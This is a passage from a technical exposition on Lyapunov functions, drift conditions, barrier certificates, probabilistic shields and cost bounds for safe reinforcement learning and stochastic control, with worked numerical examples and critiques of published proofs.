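An agent that explores at random may not need a separate controller C. In Perkins and Barto's second pendulum experiment, the agent's four actions are the two energy-raising control laws and full torque in either fixed direction. On a tenth of its steps, it picks one of the four at random instead of the one it rates best (ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1). So it sometimes picks an energy-raising law no matter how bad its ratings are, and Theorem 2 applies.

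Perkins and Barto put q at 0.1 here, with p = 1. That is too high. Exploration happens with probability 0.1, but only two of the four actions are sure to descend, so the rule supports only

q = 0.1 × 2/4 = 0.05.

The same mistake occurs in the robot-arm experiments without the constraint. The paper again puts the chance of picking a descending action at 0.1 or more, but only one of the five control laws there is known to descend from every state outside the target, so the guaranteed chance is only 0.02. The conclusion that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 still holds in both cases, since the theorem needs only some fixed positive q. But halving q multiplies the bound on the time by 2ⁿ, so for n = 5 the bound rises from 500,000 steps to 16 million.

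Both numbers are far from what happened in the pendulum experiment, where no learning trial lasted longer than 81 seconds. The bound assumes that the agent's preferred action never helps. It has the same form as a worst-case result about learning speed in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), which contains the factor (ε/A)ᴴ for A actions and a task of H steps. This factor is the probability that exploration alone produces one particular sequence of H actions. The paper adds that in many problems, favourable dynamics make exploration much more effective than in this worst case.

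A guarantee that depends on exploration no longer holds once the agent stops exploring, as in Perkins and Barto's test trials. Under ε-greedy exploration, the minimum probability of each action doesn't depend on how the agent rates the actions, but other ways of exploring may not provide a fixed q. A softmax agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its rating of the action and β is a positive constant. If the ratings differ by at most R, every action has a probability of at least e^(−βR)/A. But if learning diverges and the differences between ratings grow without limit, this minimum goes to zero.

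### Changing the learner's share over time

Perkins and colleagues worried that sharing control would limit the system's final performance, so they suggested using StaRL3 and letting r approach 1 during learning. Because r stays below 1 in every trial, each trial still ends at the target with probability 1, but the learner becomes almost unconstrained in later trials.

This works if r changes only between trials. Suppose that within one long trial, C's chance of acting at step t falls like 1/t. C still acts infinitely often, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. But the chance that C acts five times in a row starting at step t falls like 1/t⁵, which has a finite sum, so there may never be another such run. The same problem affects an agent that gradually stops exploring during a trial.

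*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) instead reduces how often the learned policy acts. Its CALF-Wrapper combines the learned policy with a fallback controller already known to bring the system to the goal set. The wrapper uses the learned policy's critic, which estimates future reward, and keeps a reference value that starts at the critic's estimate for the initial state. If the current estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed ν > 0, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the learned policy acts at step t with a small probability ρₜ, and the fallback controller acts with probability 1 − ρₜ. The probabilities ρₜ must have a finite sum.

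The wrapper inherits the fallback controller's guarantee because, with probability 1, the fallback acts alone after some finite time, as the earlier version, *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025), makes explicit. The critic's estimates have an upper limit (enforced by clipping if necessary), so the reference can rise by ν only finitely often. The random exceptions have probabilities with a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma they also stop, with probability 1. If the fallback brings the distance to the goal set to zero with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, so does the wrapper. The proof does not involve runs of descents.

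The designer can choose how long the trained policy influences the system. With ρₜ = 0.99ᵗ, for instance, the expected number of random exceptions is at most 100. But in the long run the system behaves as it would under the fallback controller, whereas under StaRL3 the learner continues to influence it indefinitely.

### When noise alone reaches the target

A guarantee of reaching the target set T with probability 1 may hold regardless of the controller. In Perkins and Barto's pendulum example, disturbances alone keep bringing the pendulum within 0.5 radians (about 30 degrees) of upright. The disturbances to its angle follow a normal distribution, which gives some probability to jumps of any size. So from every state and under every action, the next state has some chance p > 0 of being in T. The premise of Theorem 2 therefore holds for every controller, including one that leaves the motor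 off and one that always pushes the wrong way.

This p is extremely small. A hanging pendulum is 2.64 radians from the edge of the target. Over the 0.3 seconds an action lasts in this experiment, the disturbance has a standard deviation of about 0.055 radians, so reaching the target in a single jump would take a disturbance of about 48 standard deviations. Smaller disturbances can also bring the pendulum to the target by building up a swing, but that may take a long time.

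Perkins and Barto call these guarantees "very weak". They also design control laws that add energy when the pendulum has too little and brake it when it has too much. These laws return the pendulum to upright much sooner, but Theorem 2 guarantees a return with probability 1 even if the motor does nothing. An agent without the designed laws had the same guarantee, yet in many of its 999-second test trials the pendulum was never near upright. A designer can check whether the theorem's premise would still hold with the motor off. If it would, only the size of p, or a bound on the time, can show what the controller contributes.

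## When the Lyapunov function falls on average

Theorem 2 gives poor bounds because its premise counts how often L falls and ignores how far L rises in between. A condition on the expected value of L takes account of both. Take a target set T, a function L that is never negative, and a fixed average descent δ > 0. Assume that for every state s outside T and every allowed action a, the next state s′ satisfies

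E[L(s′) | s, a] ≤ L(s) − δ.

The expected number of steps until the system enters T is then at most L(s₀)/δ.

An allowed action may now raise L most of the time. An action that lowers L by 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise raises it by 1 changes L by −2 + 0.8 = −1.2 on average, so it satisfies the descent condition for δ = 1.

### The expected time to T

For the proof, let τ be the step at which the system enters T, and stop the process at step τ or step k, whichever comes first. Each step before that lowers the expected value of L by at least δ, so

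0 ≤ E[L when the process stops] ≤ L(s₀) − δ · E[min(τ, k)].

So E[min(τ, k)] ≤ L(s₀)/δ for every k. As k grows, min(τ, k) rises to τ, so the same bound holds for E[τ]. The system enters T with probability 1, because otherwise τ would have an infinite mean.

The condition distinguishes the two systems from the discussion of Theorem 2, in which L starts at 5 and falls by 1 with probability 0.05 at each step. If L otherwise stays constant, the bound equals the expected time, 100 steps. If L otherwise jumps back to 5, its expected next value from 4 is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.9, so the condition fails, as it should for such a slow system.

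L no longer needs an upper bound. A walker on the whole numbers who moves down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4 moves 0.2 closer to 0 per step on average. From 10, the expected time to reach 0 is at most 10/0.2 = 50 steps (here it is exactly 50). Theorem 2 does not apply to this walker, because the walker may go arbitrarily far up before coming down.

As under Theorem 2, there is no absolute deadline. Markov's inequality gives

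P(τ > k) ≤ L(s₀)/(δk),

so the walker misses a deadline of 500 steps at most 10% of the time. When L can change only by a limited amount per step, as it does here, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality gives a much better figure, about 0.03%.

Conditions on the expected change of L are called drift conditions. F. G. Foster used one in 1953 to show that certain queues return to a given state in finite expected time. His result covered Markov chains with countably many states, and Sean Meyn and Richard Tweedie's textbook *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* (1993) develops the theory for general state spaces. In control theory, the central early work is Harold Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967). The method of bounding the probability that a random system leaves a set dates back to Kushner's book, according to *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*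 (Xia and Cosner, 2026).

### When L need only not rise

If δ = 0, the expected next value of L may equal the present one but not exceed it. Outside T, L is then a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. Suppose this holds until the system enters T, where the process stops. For any level λ above L(s₀),

P(L ever reaches λ) ≤ L(s₀)/λ.

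This is Ville's inequality. If we freeze L when it first reaches λ or more, the frozen sequence still does not rise on average, so its expected value after k steps is at most L(s₀). That expected value is also at least λ times the probability that L has reached λ by then. If L starts at 2, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is therefore at most 0.2. This bound cannot be lowered in general, because a system that jumps to L = 10 with probability 0.2 and to L = 0 with probability 0.8 satisfies the premise.

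Theorem 1 guarantees that the system stays in the sublevel set where it started, while Theorem 2 allows it to go anywhere. Ville's inequality gives an intermediate, probabilistic guarantee. If L is at least 10 in every dangerous state and the system starts at L = 2, it stays out of danger forever with probability at least 0.8.

However, the system may never reach T. An action that leaves the state unchanged satisfies the condition with δ = 0, so an agent can repeat it forever. Even an agent that keeps moving may take infinite time on average to reach T, like the walker with equal chances of going up and down.

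### Noise that never stops

Many systems have no state in which the disturbances cease. L cannot keep falling on average near the target, where there is little left to lose and the noise pushes it up again. The usual condition for such systems is

E[L(s′) | s, a] ≤ (1 − α)L(s) + b,

with α between 0 and 1 and b ≥ 0. It applies in every state, including those in T. Applying it t times gives

E[L(sₜ)] ≤ (1 − α)ᵗ L(s₀) + b/α,

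so in the long run the mean of L is at most b/α.

Suppose the state is a single number with s′ = 0.9s + w, where the noise w is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let L(s) = s². Then E[L(s′)] = 0.81L(s) + 1, so α = 0.19 and b = 1. The long-run mean of s² is therefore at most b/α = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26, and in this example it equals that bound.

The condition also implies infinite return, meaning that the system keeps coming back to the region where L is below 2b/α, and it bounds the average time this takes. Outside that region, the expected next value of L is at most L − b, so L falls by at least b per step on average. In the example, the state returns to the interval |s| < 3.25 after every excursion, and from s = 10 the return takes at most 100 steps on average.

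Even so, the system eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1, because normally distributed noise can take any size. From every state with |s| < 10, for example, the next state lies outside that interval with probability at least p, for some fixed p > 0. The probability of staying inside for k steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which goes to zero. We used the same argument earlier to show that noise returns a pendulum with its motor off to upright with probability 1.

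What remains is a bound for a limited time. The condition implies that L rises by at most b per step on average, so L(sₜ) + b(N − t) is a supermartingale over the first N steps, and Ville's inequality gives

P(L reaches λ within N steps) ≤ (L(s₀) + bN)/λ.

If the system starts at s = 0 and the limit is |s| = 10, where L = 100, the bound is 0.1 for 10 steps. For 100 steps it is 1, which is uninformative. The true probability for 100 steps is below 0.2%, so the bound is very loose, but no method could make it independent of N. A bound that holds for all time is possible if the noise dies away near the target, so that b = 0, or if the noise is limited in size and the controller can counteract the worst case.

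### A mistaken claim of permanent safety

Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed to prove a stronger guarantee for systems in continuous time, that a condition on a control barrier function keeps noisy systems safe with probability 1. Control barrier functions are related to control Lyapunov functions and are used to keep a system inside a safe set. A zero barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the controller must choose inputs so that the expected rate of change of h is at least −h. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as the system approaches the edge. For systems without noise, this does keep h from reaching zero in finite time.

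*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) retracts the claim. Its counterexample is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk with equal chances of stepping up or down. The safe set is the numbers x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x everywhere in the safe set, so h meets the condition. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 goes below zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, and within 100 units with probability 0.92.

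The original proof fixed a small level θ and used induction over the successive times at which h crosses it. This works only if those times eventually cover the whole future. But once Brownian motion first touches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely often, so the crossing times all coincide and the induction never gets past the first one.

So and colleagues also examine reciprocal barrier functions, which grow without limit at the edge of the safe set. The original proof for these had the same gap, but the theorem survives, and they supply a new proof. From it they derive a repaired condition for h. If μ is the expected rate of change of h and σ the strength of the noise in h, the controller must ensure that

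μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α₃(h),

where α₃ is an increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. Close to the edge the last term vanishes and σ²/h grows without limit. With σ = 1, the controller must push h upwards at a rate of about 100 when h = 0.01, and at about 1,000 when h = 0.001. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already pointed out that the inputs need to be unbounded at the edge.

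A push that becomes infinite at the edge does not always keep the system from reaching it. So and colleagues consider pushes of the form μ = γσ²/hᵖ. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade, the system reaches the edge with positive probability. If p is above 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least ½, it never does.

A real motor's force is limited, so if the noise does not fade at the edge of the safe set, a designer can only guarantee safety with a probability below 1. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) presents conditions for safety with probability 1, and a different barrier function that gives the probability of staying in the safe set.

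### Agents that learn, and agents that see the noise coming

The drift condition holds for each allowed action separately, but the proofs need it for the agent's actual behaviour, which may be random and may depend on everything that has happened. If the agent picks action a with probability π(a | history), then

E[L(sₜ₊₁) | history] = Σₐ π(a | history) · E[L(s′) | sₜ, a] ≤ L(sₜ) − δ.

The middle expression is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most L(sₜ) − δ, so the average is also at most L(sₜ) − δ, whatever the weights. A learning algorithm only changes the weights, so the guarantee, like Theorem 1, covers learning agents. Choosing randomly between two allowed actions doesn't require convexity, unlike blending them into a single intermediate action.

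The equation above has a proviso. Once the state and the action are fixed, nothing else that the agent knows may help to predict the next state. Suppose there are two actions, each of which lowers L by 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise raises it by 1, and that independent coins decide the two outcomes. Either action changes L by −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 on average. Now let the agent look at both coins before it chooses, and let it prefer to stay away from T. It can raise L unless both coins say "down", which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The average change becomes

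0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28.

An agent that chooses blindly takes an expected 50 steps to get from L = 10 to 0, while one that sees the coins can avoid 0 forever with more than 99% probability. Both agents choose between the same two actions, and each action passes the test.

Theorem 1 needs no such proviso, because there every possible outcome descends, so foresight doesn't help the agent. Under a drift condition, the designer must consider what the agent can observe. A drone may sense a gust before it picks an action, or a gust may last several seconds, so that the last disturbance predicts the next one. A learner in a simulator may exploit a predictable random-number generator. The designer should therefore include in the state whatever the agent can observe about the coming noise, and require descent from each enlarged state. In the coin example, the designer would then discover before the agent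 does that no action descends when both coins show "up".

### Certificates for reaching a target safely

Ville's inequality and the bound on the expected time together give a certificate for reaching T without entering an unsafe set on the way. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, describe such certificates, known as reach-avoid supermartingales. Let p be the probability of success that the designer wants, and let λ = 1/(1 − p). The function L must satisfy four conditions:

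- L ≥ 0 everywhere.
- L ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- L ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
- Outside T, wherever L ≤ λ, the expected next value of L is at most L − δ, for one fixed δ > 0.

With probability at least p, the system then reaches T before it enters the unsafe set. The average descent ensures that the system enters T or L reaches λ in finite expected time, and by Ville's inequality L reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ = 1 − p. For p = 0.95, L must be at least 20 in the unsafe states. L doesn't have to descend where it exceeds λ, which makes it easier to find than a function that has to descend everywhere. At p = 1, λ would be infinite, and Mallik and Žikelić recommend using a classical barrier function, which proves safety for every possible outcome.

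They distinguish "angelic" certificates, for which some choice of actions makes L descend, from "demonic" ones, for which every choice does. This is the same change of quantifier that Perkins and Barto made. Formally, their agents always take the same action in the same state. But the demonic condition covers every action, so the averaging argument extends it to agents that randomise and learn.

One of their examples shows how easily the two get confused. A position starts between 2 and 3, and while it is between 0 and 100 it changes at each step by a + u + w. The agent picks a between 0 and 0.6, u is an unknown constant between −0.25 and −0.125, and w is drawn uniformly between −0.75 and 0.25. Mallik and Žikelić give a function that rises in proportion to the position. They state that it proves the demonic claim that the position stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1 whatever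 the agent does. But if the agent picks a = 0.6, the position changes on average by 0.35 + u, which is at least 0.1, so the function rises on average. An agent that always picks 0.6 passes 90 in more than 99% of runs. The function falls on average for an agent that always picks 0, so it proves only the angelic claim.

Another of their examples shows that a valid certificate can give a useless bound on the time. With a = 0.6 and u = 0.25, the position climbs by 0.6 per step on average and reaches 90 in about 150 steps. Their program only required δ to be positive, and the function it found starts at about 0.125 and falls by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step, so the bound L(s₀)/δ is about 6 trillion steps.

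### Certificates that depend on the time left

A single function has to serve for all times. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, use a different function Rᵢ for each number i of steps left. Rᵢ(s) is a cautious estimate of the probability that the system will reach T safely from s in the remaining i steps. Leaving out some slack terms, the conditions are that Rᵢ is at most 1 in T and 0 in unsafe states, that R₀ is 0 everywhere outside T, and that in all other states

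Rᵢ(s) ≤ E[Rᵢ₋₁(s′) | s].

The true probability of success satisfies the last condition with equality. By induction on i, Rᵢ never exceeds this probability, so R_H(s₀) is a lower bound on the probability of success within H steps. The estimate R must not exceed its expected next value, so 1 − R serves as L.

Mazouz and colleagues include the slack terms because they look for polynomials, which cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a set. The proof subtracts the slack from the bound. Their computational method assumes that the system's equations are polynomial and that the noise is independent from step to step with a known distribution. The theorem covers one given controller. To cover every agent, the inequality would have to hold for each allowed action.

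For a simplified aircraft model with three state variables, the simulated probability of success was 0.99. Degree-6 polynomial certificates proved a probability of at least 0.55 for 10 steps, 0.82 for 20 and 0.99 for 30, while the computing time rose from one minute to 19. For a model of the temperature in two rooms, the simulated probability was 0.85, and the 10-step certificate proved at least 0.72 at degree 6 and 0.81 at degree 8.

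Mazouz and colleagues also state a simpler version with a single function R for all times, but as printed it is wrong because it omits the condition that R be 0 outside T when no time is left. Consider a system that never moves, and let R be 1 in all safe states and 0 in unsafe ones. This R satisfies every condition except continuity, and it can be made continuous if there is a gap between the starting states and the unsafe set. The theorem would then give probability 1 of reaching the target, even from starting states outside it. This is the case δ = 0 again. For an unlimited time, the bound is still correct if something else makes the system leave the region between the start and T. Normally distributed noise does this when that region is bounded and everything outside it is either target or unsafe. For a fixed number of steps, no such assumption can replace the missing condition.

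### A budget of risk

These certificates can also determine which actions an agent may take. A shield is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces the ones it does not allow. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) builds one for an agent that must keep its probability of ever entering an unsafe state below a limit p.

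Let β(s) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of ever entering an unsafe state from s. No action makes β fall on average. The safest actions keep its expected value the same, and all others raise it. If β were used as L, a constraint that forbids L to rise on average would therefore force the agent to take the safest action every time, even when p allows more risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead attach a second number q to the state, the safety level, which is the risk that the agent may still run. It starts at p. Together with each action, the agent assigns a safety level q′ to every state that may follow, under two conditions:

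- the expected value of q′ is at most q, and
- q′(s′) is at least β(s′) for every possible next state s′.

Suppose q = 0.05 and an action leads to state A with probability 0.1 and to state B with probability 0.9, where β(A) = 0.3 and β(B) = 0.01. The agent needs at least 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039, so it may take the action. It can use the remaining 0.011 to raise the level at either state or both, for instance to 0.41 at A or to about 0.022 at B. At q = 0.03 it could not take this action with certainty, but it could still choose at random between this action and a safer one, because the first condition applies to the average over the mixture.

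By their first theorem, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most p under any policy in this enlarged system. The safety level must be 1 in an unsafe state, because β is 1 there. It is also a supermartingale that starts at p, so the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most p by Ville's inequality. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the theorem for policies that depend only on the current state and safety level, but the argument from Ville's inequality also covers an agent that learns during a run.

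The second theorem is about performance. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit p. In practice, a program computes an upper bound on β, since an underestimate would allow too much risk. As the upper bound approaches β, the reward approaches the optimum if some policy has a risk strictly below p.

Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions and known probabilities for everything that affects safety. The reward and the rest of the dynamics may be unknown. In a version of Pacman, for example, the shield needs the movements of the player and the ghost but not the positions of the coins, which still leaves more than 100,000 states.

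In the experiments, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, stayed within the limit under the shield throughout training and testing, in every environment. Two other methods for learning under constraints, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also appeared to learn the constraint but earned less reward. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than PPO without a shield. The difference was large in a task where the agent has to get past a field of lava with at most a 1% risk of falling in. There the unshielded agent took the shortest route, while the shielded agent had to discover a longer, safer one.

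The shield guarantees only that the agent avoids unsafe states. An agent that can stand still in a safe place may stay there indefinitely, and only the reward gives it an incentive to move.

### The greedy shield

Xia and Cosner add the missing average descent for systems that an agent can influence only during contact. For example, a hopping robot can push only while its foot is on the ground, and a player dribbling a ball can steer it only by kicking it. Between contacts, the state drifts with random disturbances. At each contact, it jumps to a value drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the agent's action.

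The certificate V is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in unsafe states. Wherever V is below λ outside the target set, V must fall at an average rate of at least ζ > 0 between contacts, and the agent's action at a contact must not raise V on average. Under these conditions, the system reaches the target set before it enters an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. The expected time until either the system reaches the target set or V reaches λ is at most V(s₀)/ζ.

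The shield applies the condition one contact at a time. If the agent's proposed action does not raise the expected value of V, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action known to satisfy the condition. In the "greedy" version, the substitute is the action with the lowest expected V. The agent may choose its proposals by any rule that doesn't anticipate the noise, and the proof explicitly assumes that the randomness of each contact is independent of everything before it.

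The theorem also needs V to be smooth and each contact to move the system away from the contact surface by a minimum amount. Without that minimum, infinitely many contacts could occur in a finite time, and an argument that goes from contact to contact would never get past that time. The flawed proof about barrier functions failed for the same reason. Xia and Cosner use the minimum, together with limits on the drift and the noise, to prove that infinitely many contacts cannot occur in a finite time.

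In one simulation, a ball has to travel 16 metres past three obstacles, and each kick has a random error in speed and direction. The original policy, which ignores the obstacles and aims straight at the target, hit an obstacle in 68 of 200 episodes. With the shield, the ball reached the target in all 200 without a collision. The shield replaced 60% of the kicks. Besides the certificate's test, it applied two rules that kept the ball's path and resting place at least a set distance from every obstacle. The experiment does not separate the effect of these rules from that of the test.

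In another simulation, a hopping robot lands with too much energy and must shed it over many hops, using a damper that fails at 0.3% of landings. Here the greedy shield chose every action. The table compares what Xia and Cosner proved with the simulation results.

| | Proved | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Ball: probability of success | at least 0.951 | 200 of 200 episodes |
| Ball: average number of kicks | at most 194 | 5.9 |
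| Robot: probability of success | at least 0.90 | 0.9997 |
| Robot: average time to finish | at most 200 | 32.6 |
| Robot: average number of landings | at most 1,144 | 13.8 |

The bounds on time and contacts are loose because each uses the worst case. The rate ζ has to hold at the point where V falls most slowly. The bound on landings then combines the resulting limit of 200 time units with a minimum flight time of 0.175, although the average flight lasted 2.3. The bounds on probability can be much tighter. In a third example, a drifting probe has to leave a debris field without hitting anything, and Xia and Cosner could compute the true probability of success from every starting point. They could certify a probability of at least 0.8 in 93.6% of the region where the true probability is that high.

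## From reaching the goal to bounding the cost

A limit on the number of steps also limits the cost. If no step costs more than c_max, an agent under Theorem 1 pays at most

c_max · ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉

before it enters T. Under the drift condition, its expected cost is at most c_max · L(s₀)/δ. When all steps cost the same, these bounds are as good as the bounds on time. When costs vary, they can be much too high. Suppose a delivery robot takes at most 100 steps, of which at most one is a lift ride that costs 50, and every other step costs 1. The bound is 5,000, although no trip can cost more than 149.

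### Measuring L in units of cost

A better bound comes from requiring each action to lower L by at least what the action costs. Let c(s, a) be the expected cost of action a in state s, and let c and L never be negative. Assume that for every state s outside T and every allowed action a,

c(s, a) + E[L(s′) | s, a] ≤ L(s).

An action with a higher cost must then reduce L by more. Whichever of the allowed actions the agent chooses, its expected total cost is at most L(s₀).

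The proof is the one for the expected time, with the cost of each step in place of δ. For the first k steps, whatever k is, it gives

E[cost of these steps] ≤ L(s₀) − E[L at the end] ≤ L(s₀).

As before, the agent may be learning, provided that it cannot foresee the noise. The cruder bound is a special case of this result. If L falls by δ on average, then (c_max/δ) · L falls by c_max on average, which is at least the cost of any step.

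If every step outside T has a cost of at least c_min > 0, the agent also reaches T with probability 1, in at most L(s₀)/c_min steps on average. Without a positive minimum cost, the agent may never reach T, as can also happen under the drift condition when δ = 0.

Discounting weakens the guarantee of arrival in a similar way. The condition c(s, a) + γE[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) limits the discounted cost to L(s₀). But with γ = 0.99, an agent that pays 1 per step forever has a discounted cost of only 100, so a finite bound no longer rules out an endless run. What remains is a bound on the probability of arrival,

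P(the system reaches T) ≥ 1 − (1 − γ)L(s₀)/c_min.

For γ = 0.99, c_min = 1 and L(s₀) = 20, this is 0.8. For L(s₀) = 100 it is zero.

These are all bounds on averages, so a single run can cost more than L(s₀). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a run costs at least ten times L(s₀) is at most 0.1. If the undiscounted inequality holds for every possible cost and next state, no run costs more than L(s₀).

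### A baseline's cost as the Lyapunov function

A designer who already has a controller that reaches T can take its cost-to-go as L. Let J_B(s) be the expected cost of following this baseline from s. If the baseline takes action b in s, then

J_B(s) = c(s, b) + E[J_B(s′) | s, b],

so b satisfies the condition exactly, and the agent always has at least one allowed action. Any other action a is allowed if

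c(s, a) + E[J_B(s′) | s, a] ≤ J_B(s).

The left-hand side is the cost of taking a once and following the baseline from then on. An agent that takes such actions at every step may never return to the baseline, but by the bound above, its expected cost from any state s is still at most J_B(s), the baseline's expected cost from s.

This is the policy improvement theorem of dynamic programming, extended to agents whose policy may change during a run. The standard algorithm, policy iteration, chooses the action that minimizes the left-hand side in each state, computes the cost-to-go of the resulting policy, and repeats. A descent constraint lets the agent choose any action that satisfies it, and guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the baseline.

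L can be any non-negative function, not just a baseline's exact cost-to-go, as long as every state outside T has an action that satisfies the condition. The bound is weaker if L is higher than necessary. If L(s) is below the lowest cost that any policy can achieve from s, the agent can end up in a state where no action is allowed.

At the other extreme, L can be the optimal cost-to-go J*, the lowest expected cost from each state. By Bellman's equation,

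J*(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + E[J*(s′) | s, a] },

no action can bring the right-hand side below J*(s), so the constraint allows only the actions that attain the minimum. If steps have a positive minimum cost, every allowed policy is then optimal. (If waiting is free, waiting also passes the test, and the agent may never arrive.) But a designer who knows J* has already solved the control problem and gains little from a learning agent.

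### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and a goal. The baseline goes from A to B at a cost of 5, then from B to the goal at a cost of another 5, so L(A) = 10 and L(B) = 5. At A, the agent can also gamble at a cost of 2, which leads to the goal with probability ½ and otherwise back to A. At B, it can also go to A at a cost of 0.5.

The constraint allows the gamble, because 2 + ½ · 0 + ½ · 10 = 7, which is below 10. Each gamble costs 2 and an agent that keeps gambling needs two on average, so its expected cost is 4. The constraint forbids the move from B to A, because 0.5 + 10 is more than 5. But the optimal choice from B is to go to A and gamble there, with an expected cost of 4.5.

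The agent could therefore follow a policy that beats the baseline from both states, with costs of 4 and 4.5 instead of 10 and 5, but the constraint forbids it because the test at B is based on the agent following the baseline from A, where the baseline performs badly. Perkins and Barto concede that the constraint can exclude better behaviour, and this is a small example.

Recomputing L solves the problem here. The best policy under the original constraint gambles at A and incurs a cost of 5 at B, so its cost-to-go is 4 at A and 5 at B. With these values as L, the move from B to A passes the test. Each entry in the table below is the cost of an action plus the expected next value of L.

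| Action | L(A) = 10, L(B) = 5 | L(A) = 4, L(B) = 5 | L(A) = 4, L(B) = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A: pay 5, go to B | 10, allowed | 10, forbidden | 9.5, forbidden |
| At A: gamble | 7, allowed | 4, allowed | 4, allowed |
| At B: pay 5, go to the goal | 5, allowed | 5, allowed | 5, forbidden |
| At B: pay 0.5, go to A | 10.5, forbidden | 4.5, allowed | 4.5, allowed |

After another round, only the optimal actions are left. Each update improves the guarantee but can remove actions that the agent could use before. The designer may update L during a run. As long as the new L is nowhere higher than the old one, the cost so far plus the current L still does not rise on average, so the original bound of L(s₀) holds.

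### Letting L rise for a while

On the way from B through A, L first rises from 5 to 10 and only later falls to zero. A condition that covers several steps at once can allow such a detour. The agent commits to a plan of at most m steps, which ends early if the system enters T, and the plan must satisfy

E[cost of the plan] + E[L at the end of the plan] ≤ L(s).

Adding this up over successive plans again limits the expected total cost to L(s₀).

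Take the original values L(A) = 10 and L(B) = 5, and consider the plan of going from B to A and gambling there up to n times. The left-hand side is

0.5 + 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 10 · 2⁻ⁿ = 4.5 + 6 · 2⁻ⁿ.

This is 5.25 for three gambles and 4.875 for four, so a plan needs five steps to pass the test at B. Looking five steps ahead therefore allows the better route without recomputing L.

However, the agent must carry out the plan. If it could abandon the plan at A and take any action that passes the one-step test there, it could return to B at a cost of 5, start the same plan again, and repeat this loop forever, at a cost of 5.5 per loop. It can safely switch only to a plan whose expected cost, including L at its end, is no higher than that of the rest of the old plan. Model predictive control uses the same rule when it compares each new plan with the warm start.

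The time bound of Theorem 1 also has a multi-step version. If any m consecutive allowed actions either lead into T or lower L by at least Δ in total, the system enters T within m · ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉ steps. L may rise during those m steps, so the system can leave the sublevel set where it started unless the designer limits these rises separately.

A multi-step condition can make a simple function usable. Suppose the state is a pair (x, y), and each step turns it into (2y, x/4). Two steps halve both numbers, so they also halve L = |x| + |y|. But L can rise on a single step: it goes from 1 at (0, 1) to 2 at (2, 0), and then to 0.5 at (0, 0.5).

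In principle, a function that descends at every step can replace one that descends over m steps. Let W(s) be the largest possible sum of L over m successive states starting with s, with L set to zero once the system has entered T. If W is finite, it falls by at least Δ at each step, because each step removes the first value of L from the sum and adds one that is at least Δ lower. In the example, where the drop is proportional instead of fixed, the same construction gives W = 1.25|x| + 3|y|, which falls at every step. Anything the multi-step condition can prove can therefore also be proved with a one-step condition, but W may be much harder to find or write down than L.

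### Limiting one cost while minimising another

So far L has bounded the same cost that the agent tries to reduce. In many problems the designer wants to limit one quantity, such as collisions, while the agent minimises another, such as travel time. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent minimises the expected total of a task cost c while keeping the expected total of a constraint cost d within a budget d₀. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) applies the cost bound to d.

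They start from a baseline policy that already respects the budget. Their Lyapunov function L is zero at the end of the task and at most d₀ in the starting state, and the baseline satisfies the descent condition for d. Any other policy π belongs to the set of policies "induced" by L if, in every state s,

d(s) + E_π[L(s′) | s] ≤ L(s).

By the same argument, the expected constraint cost of such a policy is at most L(s₀), and so at most d₀. This condition does not depend on the task cost, so the agent can freely reduce the task cost within the set.

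The expectation E_π also averages over the policy's own random choice of action, so a policy may give some probability to an action that would fail the test on its own, as long as the average over all its actions passes. The guarantee does not cover an agent that always picks that action instead of sampling from the policy.

### Spending the unused budget

The baseline's own expected constraint cost D_B would be a valid L, but it would leave the rest of the budget unused. If the baseline crosses 2 obstacles on average and the budget is 5, the agent could afford 3 more. Chow and colleagues therefore add an extra charge ε(s) ≥ 0 to the constraint cost, and let L(s) be the expected total of d + ε under the baseline. The condition on a new policy then becomes

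E_π[L(s′) | s] ≤ E_B[L(s′) | s] + ε(s).

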